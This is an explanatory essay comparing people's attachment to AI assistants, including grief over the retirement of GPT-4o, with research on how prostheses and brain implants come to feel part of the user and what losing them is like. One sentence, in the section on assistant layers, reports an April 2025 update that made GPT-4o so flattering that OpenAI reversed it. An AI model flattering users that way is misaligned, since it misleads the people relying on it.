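# User attachment to AI assistants, compared with attachment to prostheses and assistive devices

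## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions, drafts text and talks with its user about almost any subject. Some users become attached to their assistant. When a company withdraws the model behind an assistant, or changes the assistant's manner, part of the public reaction looks like grief. Similarly, some users of prostheses, brain implants and other assistive devices come to treat the device as part of themselves, and losing it can hurt them badly. The claim behind the comparison is that findings about devices can help explain what users of assistants go through.

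*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) describes an epilepsy patient in an Australian trial whose implant read her brain activity and signalled when a seizure was likely. The implant felt "like an alien" at first, but once she had grown used to it, she said "it was me, it became me".

In August 2025, a ChatGPT user posted a farewell to GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had just replaced. The user, who had named the model Hugh, called it a "best AI friend" and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Lai (2026) collected many similar posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*.

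The patient was talking about herself, while the ChatGPT user was talking about somebody else. The written answers in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) suggest that seeing AI as just a tool is more common than either attitude. One respondent would swap their current AI for a better one "with zero emotional response". Whether losing an assistant is like losing a part of oneself, a tool or a companion probably depends on the person, and what would help depends on which it is.

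During the GPT-4o protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). That may be true when the comparison is with phones and word processors, but the epilepsy patient's case is a reason to doubt that it is true of technology in general.

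Neither she nor Hugh's user is typical, though. Of the six patients interviewed, only she described a fusion with the device. Another said it was not "an integral part of me", and a third became depressed while using it. Days before OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reported that, by the company's own count, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day.

### How many people use AI for support or company

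Estimates run from 4% to a third, partly because the surveys count different things and partly because they ask different age groups.

The broadest American figure comes from the survey Elon University ran with The Washington Post in May 2026, which found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI in the previous six months for personal, emotional or social purposes. That category includes anyone who used a chatbot for amusement, the most common purpose, at 66% of the group. About a fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or roughly 5% of internet-using adults. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and got results close to that lower number. About 10% used chatbots for advice or emotional support and 4% for companionship, according to KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*.

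Young people report much more. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

People who use AI for company would not necessarily be hurt by losing it. Elon University asked the 27% in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters: 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. These answers are an imperfect guide to how people react when a company retires one model, because the question was about losing such conversations altogether. Hugh's user, for example, mourned despite still having ChatGPT.

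### Self, body and tool

Everyone has a self-model, a partly unconscious representation of what belongs to them and what they can do. It lets a person judge at a glance whether they can fit through a gap in a crowd. If the same person puts on a large rucksack, they will knock into people for the first half hour, because their self-model doesn't yet include the rucksack.

Embodiment means experiencing or representing a device as part of one's body. Researchers usually measure it through two feelings, ownership and sense of agency, which can occur separately. Ownership is the feeling that a limb or device belongs to one's own body. Sense of agency is the feeling that one is the author of an action, or controls the thing that performs it. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient feels ownership of the leg but no agency over the kick. People using a computer mouse feel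 in full control of the pointer without feeling that it is part of their body.

Studies define embodiment differently. In *The benefits of sensation on the experience of a hand*, Graczyk, Gill and colleagues (2019) worked with two men who had tried a prosthetic hand with restored touch. The researchers classed a remark as embodiment if it concerned ownership of the hand, a feeling of wholeness, or a sense that the hand was still there after the stimulation stopped. These criteria omit agency, so two papers that both report "embodiment" may not have measured the same thing.

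People's grammar often shows when a device feels like part of them. For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine users of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. One of them, Nicole, used hers to control a robotic arm. On about the second day of training, she said, it "became my arm", and she began reporting what she had done instead of what the arm had done. *Consent in flux*, a paper on informed consent that retells her case, reports another sign of this feeling, that users tended to blame themselves when the interface made an error. One was annoyed at not having concentrated properly.

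That sign is awkward to apply to assistants. Someone who says "I should have checked" after an assistant invents a quotation is accepting blame as a supervisor would, which is different from feeling that the invention was their own mistake.

A device is incorporated when its user takes it as part of the self. It extends the self when it adds reach or ability but remains a tool, as a ladder does for the person who climbs it. Glasses worn since childhood are often closer to incorporation. Their owner, on misplacing them, says "I can't see" before looking for them. One person may incorporate a kind of device that remains a tool for another. Neil, another participant in the interviews with Nicole, said that operating the interface usually felt like "using a tool". Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. Gilbert and colleagues write both that the epilepsy patient incorporated her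 implant and that it became an extension of her self, but by the definitions here, she incorporated it.

An assistant has no place on the body, so bodily ownership hardly arises. If people do incorporate assistants, it must be through the other half of the self-model, which covers what a person can do. Someone might come to count "I write good letters in French" among their own abilities without noting that the ability depends on the assistant. It is hard to tell from the way people talk whether this happens. One Elon University respondent said an assistant can "augment my thinking", which suggests extension and possibly incorporation, but in the next sentence called it "a professorial consultant", which suggests a separate person.

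### What an assistant consists of

An AI assistant is harder to point to than a patient's implant, because what the user sees in the chat window comes from layers that a company can change separately.

The model weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to text. The system prompt is written instructions about tone, limits and behaviour that the company places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Memory is stored text, such as notes about the user or extracts from past conversations, that the software feeds back to the model. What a user tells the assistant does not change the weights. The interface is the app itself, including its window, menus and any voice it has.

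The persona is the stable character, tone and manner that users meet. It comes from the weights, the system prompt and the memory together, so it is not a separate component, and users often add to it. In the Elon University survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had named it.

Companies change these layers in several ways. Deprecation is a company's notice that it will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal. An update replaces a model with a revised version under the same name, or changes the instructions the company gives it. A routing change sends some messages to a model other than the one the user selected.

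| Layer | Retirement | Update | Routing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Users lose access; another model answers | A revised version usually takes over | Another model answers some messages |
| System prompt | The successor normally has its own | May change, sometimes without any change to the weights | May differ with the model that answers |
| Memory | Normally stays, but a different model reads it | Normally stays | Normally stays |
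| Persona | Changes unless somebody rebuilds it | Can shift a little or a lot | Can shift in mid-conversation |
| Interface | Stays | Stays | Stays |

GPT-4o's users experienced all three. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists an April 2025 update that made the model so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update, routing that could switch models mid-chat when the subject turned sensitive or emotional, and the model's retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026. A model retired from an app may still be available to software developers through a separate channel. But Wu notes that OpenAI's most recent fixed version of GPT-4o for developers dates from November 2024, and that no fixed version exists of the later model that people had been talking to in ChatGPT.

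The bottom row of the table probably explains why the distress puzzles outsiders. The app is still there, and the user's notes and old conversations usually are too. But in *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and reports that after major updates, users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika said their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Identity discontinuity is this perception that an assistant is no longer the same individual after a change. The nearest equivalent among devices might be a prosthetic hand whose maker replaces the controller overnight but leaves the casing unchanged.

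Users disagree about which layer makes a companion the individual it is. One person in Lai's collection wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", evidently identifying Rui with the weights. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, so they must have thought that the persona could be moved.

### Three kinds of bond

Functional dependence means needing a device or assistant to do something one could not do as well without it. If it is lost, the work should get slower or worse, or not get done, and an equally capable replacement should fix this after some relearning. One GPT-4o user with a creative business called the model's sudden withdrawal "a huge blow to business". Unlike a prosthetic hand, which replaces a hand that was already missing, an assistant can create the need it serves. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, talking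 to KQED, borrowed the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's line that every augmentation is also an amputation: people who always have a calculator may not learn to calculate.

If a person has incorporated a device or assistant, losing it should leave them feeling diminished, or unsure of what they can do, more than bereaved. A substitute that is just as good on paper will not help at once, because the person's self-model has to absorb it, which can take a while. The epilepsy patient, for example, at first experienced her implant as alien and only later as herself.

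Interpersonal attachment is a bond with something experienced as another individual, such as a friend or partner. People with this attachment can be expected to grieve when they lose its object, and a more capable replacement may not ease their grief and may even worsen it. One student told Altman that GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Someone who was only functionally dependent on GPT-4o would have wanted to know whether GPT-5 could do the same tasks.

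One person can have more than one of these bonds. Gilbert and colleagues judge that the epilepsy patient was functionally dependent on her implant and had also incorporated it, and she compared it to a teddy bear, which suggests a kind of companionship. Newsday describes Scott Criqui, a human resources executive who calls AI a "thought partner". He gave a chatbot a statement of his values and the results of his personality assessments, and now discusses big decisions with the resulting "personal coach". He also wonders whether he leans on it when he could be talking to friends and colleagues. The coach could be a tool, a companion or part of Criqui's own deliberation.

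Device research has the most to offer on incorporation, but this is also where the evidence about assistants looks thinnest. Lai found two main themes in the GPT-4o posts, instrumental dependency and relational attachment. These match functional dependence and interpersonal attachment fairly well, but neither matches incorporation. Perhaps few users experienced incorporation. Or perhaps a public campaign to save a model attracts people who think of the model as someone, while people who have lost some of their own competence complain elsewhere or do not notice the loss.

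No established field studies this comparison. Rehabilitation researchers and neuroethicists study devices, often by interviewing a handful of people at length. Research on assistants relies on surveys and on thousands of public posts by people the researchers mostly never meet. Pataranutaporn thinks that even studying people and chatbots alone almost needs "a new science". Applying a finding about implants to assistants therefore requires an inference across two separate literatures, and that inference is only as strong as the case that the same kind of bond exists in both cases.

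## How a device becomes part of its user

Most of what researchers know about how an object starts to feel like part of the body is from experiments in which people with two healthy hands looked at a rubber hand. Studies of prosthesis users came later, and their results are harder to interpret.

### The rubber hand illusion

Botvinick and Cohen introduced the rubber hand illusion in 1998. The participant sits at a table with their left arm hidden behind a screen and looks at a life-sized rubber left hand in front of them. The experimenter strokes both hands with small paintbrushes, matching the timing of the strokes as closely as possible.

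Ten people took part in the first experiment. After ten minutes of stroking, they described the experience in their own words and then affirmed or denied nine statements about it. They seemed to feel the touch of the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. Eight used words of ownership without prompting, including one who recalled "thinking it was actually my own".

The second experiment tested whether the illusion affected behaviour. Before and after the stroking, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the stroking, they stopped on average 23 mm closer to the rubber hand, and the shift was larger in people who had felt the illusion for longer. Researchers call this shift proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

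A control group received the same stroking with a slight lag between the two brushes. They felt the illusion for 7% of the time on average, against 42% in the synchronous group, and their reaches moved 13 mm away from the rubber hand. Both groups saw the same hand and felt the same kind of brushing, so the difference must have come from the timing. Botvinick and Cohen proposed that sight, touch and position sense normally place a hand in the same location, and that when a seen touch and a felt touch coincide but the seen and felt positions differ, the brain reconciles them by shifting the felt position of the real hand.

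*Prosthetic embodiment*, a systematic review by Zbinden, Lendaro and Ortiz-Catalan (2022), reports that about a third of people feel the rubber hand illusion weakly or not at all. Drift, the shift in where people feel their real hand to be, is also a doubtful measure of ownership. In *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, Rohde and colleagues (2011) found that drift and ownership do not always occur together. They concluded that prolonged asynchronous stroking itself prevents drift. If so, using it as the control condition in the original experiment exaggerated the effect of synchronous stroking. In another experiment described in the review, shifting the participant's real hand changed the drift but not the reported ownership.

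Suggestion may also explain some of the reports. Someone who watches two brushes moving in step can probably guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. *Individual Differences in the Rubber Hand Illusion Are Related to Sensory Suggestibility* links how strongly people feel the illusion to how suggestible they are, and NeuroBanter's *What’s up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020) describes studies at Sussex that re-examined both the ownership reports and the drift. The asynchronous condition only partly controls for suggestion, because participants can also guess that mismatched strokes are not supposed to produce the illusion.

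### Ownership, agency and location

Longo and Haggard (2012) describe a study in which they and their colleagues tried to identify the components of the rubber hand experience. They put 131 people through the illusion, gave them a questionnaire and looked for groups of statements that people tended to rate alike. According to *The rubber hand illusion questionnaire*, the 27 statements fell into four groups: embodiment of the rubber hand, loss of one's own hand, movement, and affect. The embodiment group divided further into ownership, agency and location, which is the feeling that the real hand is where the rubber hand is. Participants don't move in the standard version of the illusion, so agency meant feeling that they could have moved the rubber hand.

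The evidence for this division is weaker than its popularity suggests. Romano, Maravita and Perugini (2021) gave the same questionnaire to 298 people in *Psychometric properties of the embodiment scale for the rubber hand illusion*. The answers about embodiment again grouped together, but they separated into the three parts only in a second-best solution.

Experiments that change either ownership (the feeling that a limb is one's own) or agency (the feeling of controlling it) without changing the other are better evidence that the two are distinct. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* (Zbinden, Lendaro and Ortiz-Catalan, 2022) reports that when a rubber hand moves with the participant's own, placing it further away weakens ownership but apparently not agency. *Measuring embodiment* (Segil, Roldan and Graczyk, 2022) notes that prosthesis users can likewise feel in control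 of a limb's movements without feeling that the limb is theirs. In ordinary life the two feelings usually occur together, and each seems to strengthen the other.

Ownership and agency probably arise in different ways. Ownership depends largely on agreement between the senses, as in the stroking experiment, while agency depends on agreement between what a person intended and what happened. According to the comparator model, a widely used account of agency, the brain sends a copy of each command to the muscles to a part of the motor system that predicts how the movement will look and feel. If the prediction matches what follows, the person feels that they made the movement.

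Researchers can test for agency without asking about it. People judge the gap between pressing a button and hearing a tone to be shorter when they pressed it voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. This effect is called intentional binding.

Of the two feelings, only agency is likely to extend to an assistant, since people can feel it over events outside their bodies.

### Measuring embodiment in prosthesis users

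In their review, Zbinden and colleagues found 120 articles on prosthetics that used the word "embodiment". Of these, 34 never defined it, and the other 86 contained 125 definitions. Of the definitions, 71 described an experience, such as perceiving the prosthesis as part of the body, 49 described a process in which the prosthesis becomes part of the brain's representation of the body, and five mixed the two.

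The reviewers prefer to define embodiment as an experience made up of ownership and agency, because researchers can measure both. They treat location as an influence on the other two. Segil and colleagues keep a third component but broaden it to cover everything a person knows or senses about the structure of their body.

The methods vary as much as the definitions. Of 98 articles that measured ownership or agency, 61 used some form of the rubber hand illusion, only 28 tested people with the prosthesis in use, and the remaining nine relied on interviews or questionnaires. The physical measures all have problems. In an early study, the temperature of the real hand dropped, which was taken as a sign that ownership had shifted to the rubber one, but this drop has proved hard to reproduce. People also sweat more when someone threatens a rubber hand they feel is theirs, but nobody has shown that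 this response is sensitive enough to compare prostheses.

Laboratory tests can miss a sense of ownership that people describe in daily life. The reviewers' own group studied four people with arm prostheses anchored in the bone and connected to their nerves and muscles. All four spoke of the prosthesis in daily life as part of their body, but none reported ownership of it when the researchers ran the rubber hand procedure on it. None felt the standard illusion in their intact arm either, so they may have been among the third or so of people on whom it does not work.

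Questionnaires written for prosthesis users avoid that difficulty. Bekrater-Bodmann (2020) developed the Prosthesis Embodiment Scale in *Perceptual correlates of successful body–prosthesis interaction in lower limb amputees* by adapting statements from the rubber hand research and testing thirteen on 118 people who had lost part of one leg. Ten passed the statistical checks. One of the rejected items asked whether the prosthesis looked like the other leg, which is true of few modern leg prostheses.

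The user puts on the prosthesis, looks at it for about a minute and rates eight of the ten statements, then walks around for about half a minute and rates the two about control. Ratings run from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and the score is the mean of the ten ratings. The table gives the average rating for each statement in Bekrater-Bodmann's sample.

| Statement, shortened | Part of the scale | Average rating |
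|---|---|---|
| The prosthesis is my leg | Ownership and integrity | 1.37 |
| It belongs to me | Ownership and integrity | 1.90 |
| It is part of my body | Ownership and integrity | 1.39 |
| Looking at it is like looking at my own leg | Ownership and integrity | −0.25 |
| It feels as if I had two legs | Ownership and integrity | 1.03 |
| My body feels complete | Ownership and integrity | 1.15 |
| It is where I would expect my leg to be | Anatomical plausibility | 2.19 |
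| Its posture is like a real leg's | Anatomical plausibility | 1.15 |
| It moves the way I want | Agency | 2.14 |
| I am in control of it | Agency | 2.33 |

The ten ratings average 1.44, which is the mean score for the sample. About 86% of participants scored above zero. Bekrater-Bodmann counts any score above zero as affirming embodiment, but leaves open how high a score must be before the embodiment is substantial.

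A user can score above zero without feeling any ownership. If a user gives +3 to the two statements about control and the two about position, and −1 to all six about ownership and integrity, the ten ratings total 6 and the average score is 0.6. This person would count among the 86% despite denying that the prosthesis is their leg or part of their body.

The scale is fairly stable. When 32 people answered again at least two months later about the same prosthesis, their two scores correlated at 0.84. For 16 people who had changed prostheses in between, the correlation was 0.55. Their scores changed more, though not consistently up or down, which suggests that embodiment depends on the device as well as the person, but the sample is too small to estimate how much the device matters.

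Newer studies may report very different numbers for the same ten statements. *The German adaptation of the Amputee Body Image Scale* uses a revised scoring method with totals from 0 to 27.

### Whether the brain treats a prosthesis as a hand

Engineers and journalists often say that the brain of an experienced user comes to treat the prosthesis as a hand. Two brain-imaging studies of the same volunteers provide evidence about this claim, but their results seem contradictory at first.

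van den Heiligenberg, Orlov and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, recruited 32 people with one hand, half of them amputees and half born that way, and 24 people with two. The participants looked at pictures of hands, objects and prostheses during functional MRI, which tracks local brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In each person, the researchers located the parts of the visual cortex that respond more to hands than to objects. They also scored how much each one-handed person used a prosthesis, combining hours of wear with how often they used it for 27 everyday tasks, such as taking money out of a wallet.

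People who used a prosthesis more showed stronger responses to pictures of prostheses in these hand-selective areas. The correlation was 0.52 for their own prosthesis (25 people) and 0.51 for somebody else's working prosthesis, such as a hook (31 people), so use accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in response between people. For purely cosmetic hands the correlation was 0.33, which could have been chance. People who used a prosthesis more also showed closer coupling at rest between activity in the visual hand areas and activity in the movement and touch area for the missing hand (a correlation of 0.55).

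Simply seeing prostheses did not seem to have this effect. Some of the two-handed participants were friends or relatives of prosthesis users, but how often they saw one being used was almost unrelated to their response to working prostheses (0.03).

A strong response in a hand-selective area does not show that the response resembles the one to a hand, because the same area also responds to tools. The finding is therefore weaker evidence for the popular claim than it looks. In *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020) reanalyzed the scans. The earlier analysis had averaged activity over a hand-selective area, whereas they compared patterns of activity across a body-selective one.

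In two-handed people, the pattern for cosmetic prostheses was close to that for hands, and the pattern for hooks was close to that for tools. In one-handed people, the patterns for the two kinds of prosthesis were closer to each other and further from those for hands and tools, as though prostheses formed a separate category. The difference between the groups was moderate to large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. People who used a prosthesis more also showed this separation more strongly (a correlation of 0.43), but use had no relation to how hand-like the pattern was (−0.03).

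Maimon-Mor and Makin then looked at 26 people's responses to their own prosthesis, where a hand-like pattern would be most likely. The users' responses were less similar to their responses to hands than controls' responses to the same type of prosthesis were, by about 0.56 standard deviations, or about 0.85 when the researchers matched the devices by appearance. The users' responses to their own prosthesis also differed more from their responses to tools than controls' did in the first comparison, but not reliably in the second.

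Both results can be true because one concerns the strength of a response and the other its pattern. In an area with only four measuring points, pictures of hands might produce readings of 4, 1, 4 and 1, an average of 2.5. For an occasional user, a prosthesis might produce 2, 1, 2 and 1, a weaker response in the same pattern. For a daily user, it might produce 1, 4, 1 and 4. The daily user's average is higher, at 2.5 rather than 1.5, which is the sort of difference the 2018 analysis found, but the pattern is the reverse of the one for hands.

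The popular claim is therefore wrong about the visual cortex, at least in this group. It may still hold elsewhere in the brain, since the participants lay still and looked at photographs, and areas that plan movement could behave differently. The hands in the photographs were not the participants' own. Maimon-Mor and Makin also suggest that the visual cortex might represent a prosthesis as a body part other than a hand. Both papers used the same volunteers, so another laboratory would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on it heavily.

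Maimon-Mor, Obasi and colleagues (2020), in *Talking with Your (Artificial) Hands*, measured what users feel by asking 44 one-handed people to rate their agreement with five statements about embodiment, again from −3 to +3. The average was 0.47, which is slight agreement, but individual answers covered the whole range. Some people evidently do feel that the prosthesis is their hand, and the scans do not show that this feeling is mistaken.

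### Conditions that favour embodiment

Daily use has the most consistent support in evidence from prosthesis users. Among the same 44 people, embodiment correlated with everyday use at 0.53. To supplement the questionnaires, Maimon-Mor and colleagues put motion sensors on 25 of them and recorded their gestures as they described pictures and retold cartoons, without telling them that gesture was being studied. People who used their prosthesis more in daily life also gestured more with it (0.55). The correlation between gesture and the embodiment score was weaker (0.37) and could have been due to chance.

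None of this shows whether people embody a prosthesis because they use it or use it because it feels like theirs. *After a Hand Was Lent* gives some support to the first possibility. In its experiment with a moving rubber hand, embodiment ratings rose gradually while the hand's movements matched the participant's own and fell during a two-minute interruption, but breaks of several seconds made no difference. These effects, measured over minutes with a rubber hand, may be a poor guide to how people embody a prosthesis over years.

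The largest of these surveys seems to give less support for a link between daily use and embodiment. Bekrater-Bodmann (2021), in *Factors Associated With Prosthesis Embodiment and Its Importance for Prosthetic Satisfaction*, questioned 166 leg amputees, including the 118 from the earlier study, and tested many factors at once. Frequency of use predicted embodiment, but no longer did so reliably once the analysis accounted for mobility, the look of the prosthesis and sensations at the stump. However, most participants gave the highest possible answer for frequency, so the survey had little chance of detecting an effect.

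The survey's closest measure of reliable control was how well people said they could get around on their prosthesis. This mobility rating had the strongest link with embodiment of any factor. With the other factors held constant, mobility one standard deviation higher was associated with embodiment about a third of a standard deviation higher. Laboratory studies of agency are consistent with this finding, since people's sense of agency weakens or disappears when a movement happens without their intending it.

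More sophisticated control does not seem to be enough to make a device feel like part of its user. *Perspectives on the comparative benefits of body-powered and myoelectric upper limb prostheses* compared arm prostheses worked by body movements with motorised ones worked by muscle signals. It found no significant difference in users' sense of ownership or agency, although their answers varied widely.

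Laboratory evidence on timely feedback is strong, but there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In their second paper, Zbinden and colleagues report that a mismatch of 300 to 400 milliseconds between seen and felt touch is enough to weaken ownership of a rubber hand. People notice a lag between their movement and the sight of it at about 200 milliseconds, and their sense of agency declines as the lag grows. The limit is not sharp, because participants in one experiment still attributed a movement to themselves when it came 1,100 milliseconds late. The sense of agency over events outside the body may tolerate longer delays, so these figures do not rule out a feeling of agency over what an assistant writes.

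The best evidence from daily life comes from two men with prosthetic hands that restored touch. Pressure on the prosthetic fingertips triggered electrodes around a nerve in the arm, and the men felt the touch in the missing hand. Graczyk and colleagues had them wear the prosthesis at home with sensation off, then on, then off again, and concluded from the men's diaries and interviews that sensation contributed to embodiment and confidence. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two participants, and both knew when the sensation was on.

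Anatomical fit matters more for ownership than for agency. The rubber hand illusion is weaker when the rubber hand lies more than 20 to 30 cm from the real one or points the wrong way. Wooden hands and metal robot hands have also produced the illusion, but objects not shaped like a hand mostly have not. It is unclear how close the resemblance must be, since *The toolish hand illusion* attributes the embodiment of a mechanical grabber to its similarity to a hand.

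Among the leg amputees, a more lifelike prosthesis was linked to higher embodiment, almost as strongly as mobility was. Higher embodiment was more weakly linked to a longer stump, less stump pain and a prosthesis that did not cause unpleasant sensations in the stump. Part of "fit" may therefore be comfort. Together with mobility, sex and age, these factors explained 36% of the variation in embodiment.

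### Satisfaction and continued use

People who embody their prosthesis tend to be more satisfied with it. In Bekrater-Bodmann's first study, the correlation between embodiment and satisfaction was 0.34 for the prosthesis's looks and 0.39 for how it worked.

In the larger survey, the factors already listed explained 14.3% of the variation in satisfaction with looks, and adding embodiment raised this to 18.6%. For satisfaction with function, the figure rose from 18.1% to 23.9%. These gains are real but small, and the effect could run the other way, with people coming to accept a leg as their own because they already like it. Mobility no longer predicted satisfaction with function once embodiment was included. A leg that works well may satisfy people partly because it comes to feel like theirs, but a survey taken at one moment cannot establish that.

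The case that embodiment keeps people using a device is weaker. Zbinden and colleagues reject as unfounded the claim that users must embody a prosthesis to accept it. Ease of use may matter more. In a survey of 402 people, *Prosthesis usability experience is associated with extent of upper limb prosthesis adoption* found that those with a better experience of using their arm prosthesis had adopted it more fully. Users of motorised hands with several movable joints had adopted theirs less fully than users of simpler body-powered ones, which does not fit well with the idea that people keep whatever most resembles the limb they lost.

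The evidence linking embodiment to everyday use comes from people who reported both at about the same time. To show that embodiment prevents rejection, researchers would have to measure it soon after fitting and then see who was still wearing the prosthesis a year or two later.

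## What people go through when a device is lost or taken away

### The hand map after amputation

People who lose an arm often still feel it, and many find they can still move the missing fingers. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what happens to the brain area that served the hand. The sensorimotor cortex, a strip across the top of the brain, contains a rough map of the body, with a patch for each part. In early experiments on monkeys, the patch for a lost hand began to respond to signals from body parts next to it on the map, such as the face. Many researchers concluded that these parts take over the unused patch.

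Earlier human studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show whether any one person's body map had changed. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm, then three and six months afterwards. One was scanned again after a year and a half and another after five years. In the scanner they tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation they did the same tasks, using their phantom fingers for the tapping. Muscles in the stump contracted, and the cortex responded when they tried to move the phantom hand but not when they imagined it moving, so they were not just imagining the movements.

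In three people scanned before and after an amputation, the brain's map of the hand barely changed. For each finger, the correlation between the patterns of activity before the amputation and six months after it was between 0.68 and 0.91, within the normal range for 16 two-handed people scanned over the same period. The researchers also trained a program on the early scans to recognise which finger was moving, then tested it on later scans of them moving their phantom fingers. It was right about 90% of the time for the person scanned after a year and a half, and 67% for the person scanned after five years, whose control of the hand had been poor even before the operation. The brain area that responds to the lips had not spread into the hand's area. The sample was small, but 26 other people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps.

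The study by Schone and colleagues is not evidence that the brain keeps a place for a lost device. The hand had its patch of cortex long before the amputation, and the researchers think that signals from within the brain, such as commands to move, can maintain it. Nobody has shown that a prosthesis or an implant acquires such a patch. There is evidence that prostheses form their own category in the visual cortex, but that is a different part of the brain, and the evidence does not come from people who had lost their device. To find out whether a lost device leaves a trace, researchers would have to scan users before and after they lose it.

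"Phantom" phone vibrations are no better as evidence of how people react to losing a device, because the students studied still had their phones. Drouin, Kaiser and Miller (2012), in *Phantom vibrations among undergraduates*, found that 89% of 290 students had felt their phone vibrate when it had not. Someone who is half expecting a message probably mistakes the rub of clothing for a vibration.

### The NeuroVista trial

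The best evidence on losing a device that has become part of its user comes from Rita Leggett, the epilepsy patient who said of her implant, "it became me". The Seattle company NeuroVista made the implant, and surgeons in Melbourne put it into 15 people whose medication did not control their seizures.

Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its electrical activity. Wires under the skin carried the signal to a unit in the chest, which sent it on to a handheld device. Once the system had recorded about half a dozen of a patient's typical seizures, the researchers could fit a prediction algorithm to that patient, and from then on a red light meant that a seizure was likely. Leggett's first warning came at the hairdresser's, and she had time to get home to bed, according to Kenneally (2021), in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

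Leggett learned to take a fast-acting drug when the light came on. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that she had been having about three seizures a month but had none during the two-year trial. The device worked remarkably well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial.

The philosopher Frederic Gilbert later traced and interviewed six of the 15. The table sums up what they told him and his colleagues. Leggett is Patient 6.

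| Patient | Feeling of control | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greater; could "push on" with activities such as cricket | Same person, but more confident |
| 2 | More confident about doing unaccustomed things | Saw the effects as a natural result of the algorithm's development |
| 3 | Felt she had none | Felt different from everyone, all the time; became depressed |
| 4 | Ignored the warnings | Device not an integral part of the self |
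| 5 | More confident in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | Felt she could do anything | Device became part of her |

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the device had changed two of the six patients' sense of self, in opposite directions. Patient 3 had had seizures since she was sixteen and had coped largely by pretending they did not exist. With the device "always beeping and always red", she could no longer pretend. She had been depressed before and recognised the feeling when it returned. Patient 4 had the same equipment but described having "just kept on doing my own thing".

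Postan (2020) argues in *Narrative Devices* that this analysis takes too narrow a view of how information from a device can affect identity. On a broader view, Patient 1's new confidence might also count.

Unlike those who were sorry to lose the implant, Hannah Galvin was enormously relieved when surgeons took hers out. Galvin, who told Kenneally about her time in the trial, had also tried to ignore her epilepsy until the device detected as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She felt as if there were someone else inside her head.

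The interviews have two weaknesses as evidence about attachment. Gilbert did not reach Leggett until 2015, two years after she lost her implant, so she already missed it when she described living with it. He has also noticed, over several trials of new implants, that patients with poor results sometimes stop replying to him. If that happened here, the six may have been happier with their devices than the other nine.

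### How Leggett lost her implant

In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money. The company had spent 70 million dollars, and investors were uneasy about a product that required opening the skull. The battery was designed to last three years. Without the company, nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the site became infected. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to have hers removed.

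Leggett later said that switching the device off "was the beginning of a mourning period for me". Her seizures came back. She cried over her lost independence, doubted herself, and kept feeling that she had forgotten something or left it behind. Nobody offered her counselling. She wept and said "I miss my device" when Kenneally visited in 2020, more than six years after the removal.

She also said of the implant, "It's like it's there but it's not there." She may have been describing a habit of relying on it. The remark sounds like a description of a phantom limb, but the implant only recorded her brain activity, and the warnings came from the handheld unit, so it is hard to see what sensation from the implant her brain could have kept producing.

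Other parts of her story fit less well with the idea that she had lost an indispensable part of herself. While she still had the implant, she took off the handheld unit for her wedding because it didn't go with her dress, and felt she would be all right. She also learned from the experience to recognise the early signs of a seizure, which she used to miss because the previous one had left her foggy for so long. Now, when she notices an odd, "flip-floppy" feeling, she sometimes asks her husband what he thinks, and usually takes a pill. By the time Kenneally's article appeared, she was free of seizures. She said that the loss was terrible, that what she had gained was valuable, and that she would love another implant.

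### What researchers have recorded about explantation

*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 publications on explantation, the surgical removal of all or part of an implant. Sixty-six were about deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send current into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and 17 were about spinal cord stimulators, which treat chronic pain. Only seven were about brain-computer interfaces, which include Leggett's implant.

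Most of this literature is about surgery. Medical complications led to removal in 83% of the publications, and 67 of the 100 mentioned infection. Forty-four reported hardware faults, and 26 reported a lack of benefit. Only seven discussed identity in any depth, and one of those was a paper on Leggett by Gilbert and two colleagues. Much of the later philosophical debate is also based on her case, so a long list of articles about implants and the self can suggest far more evidence than there is.

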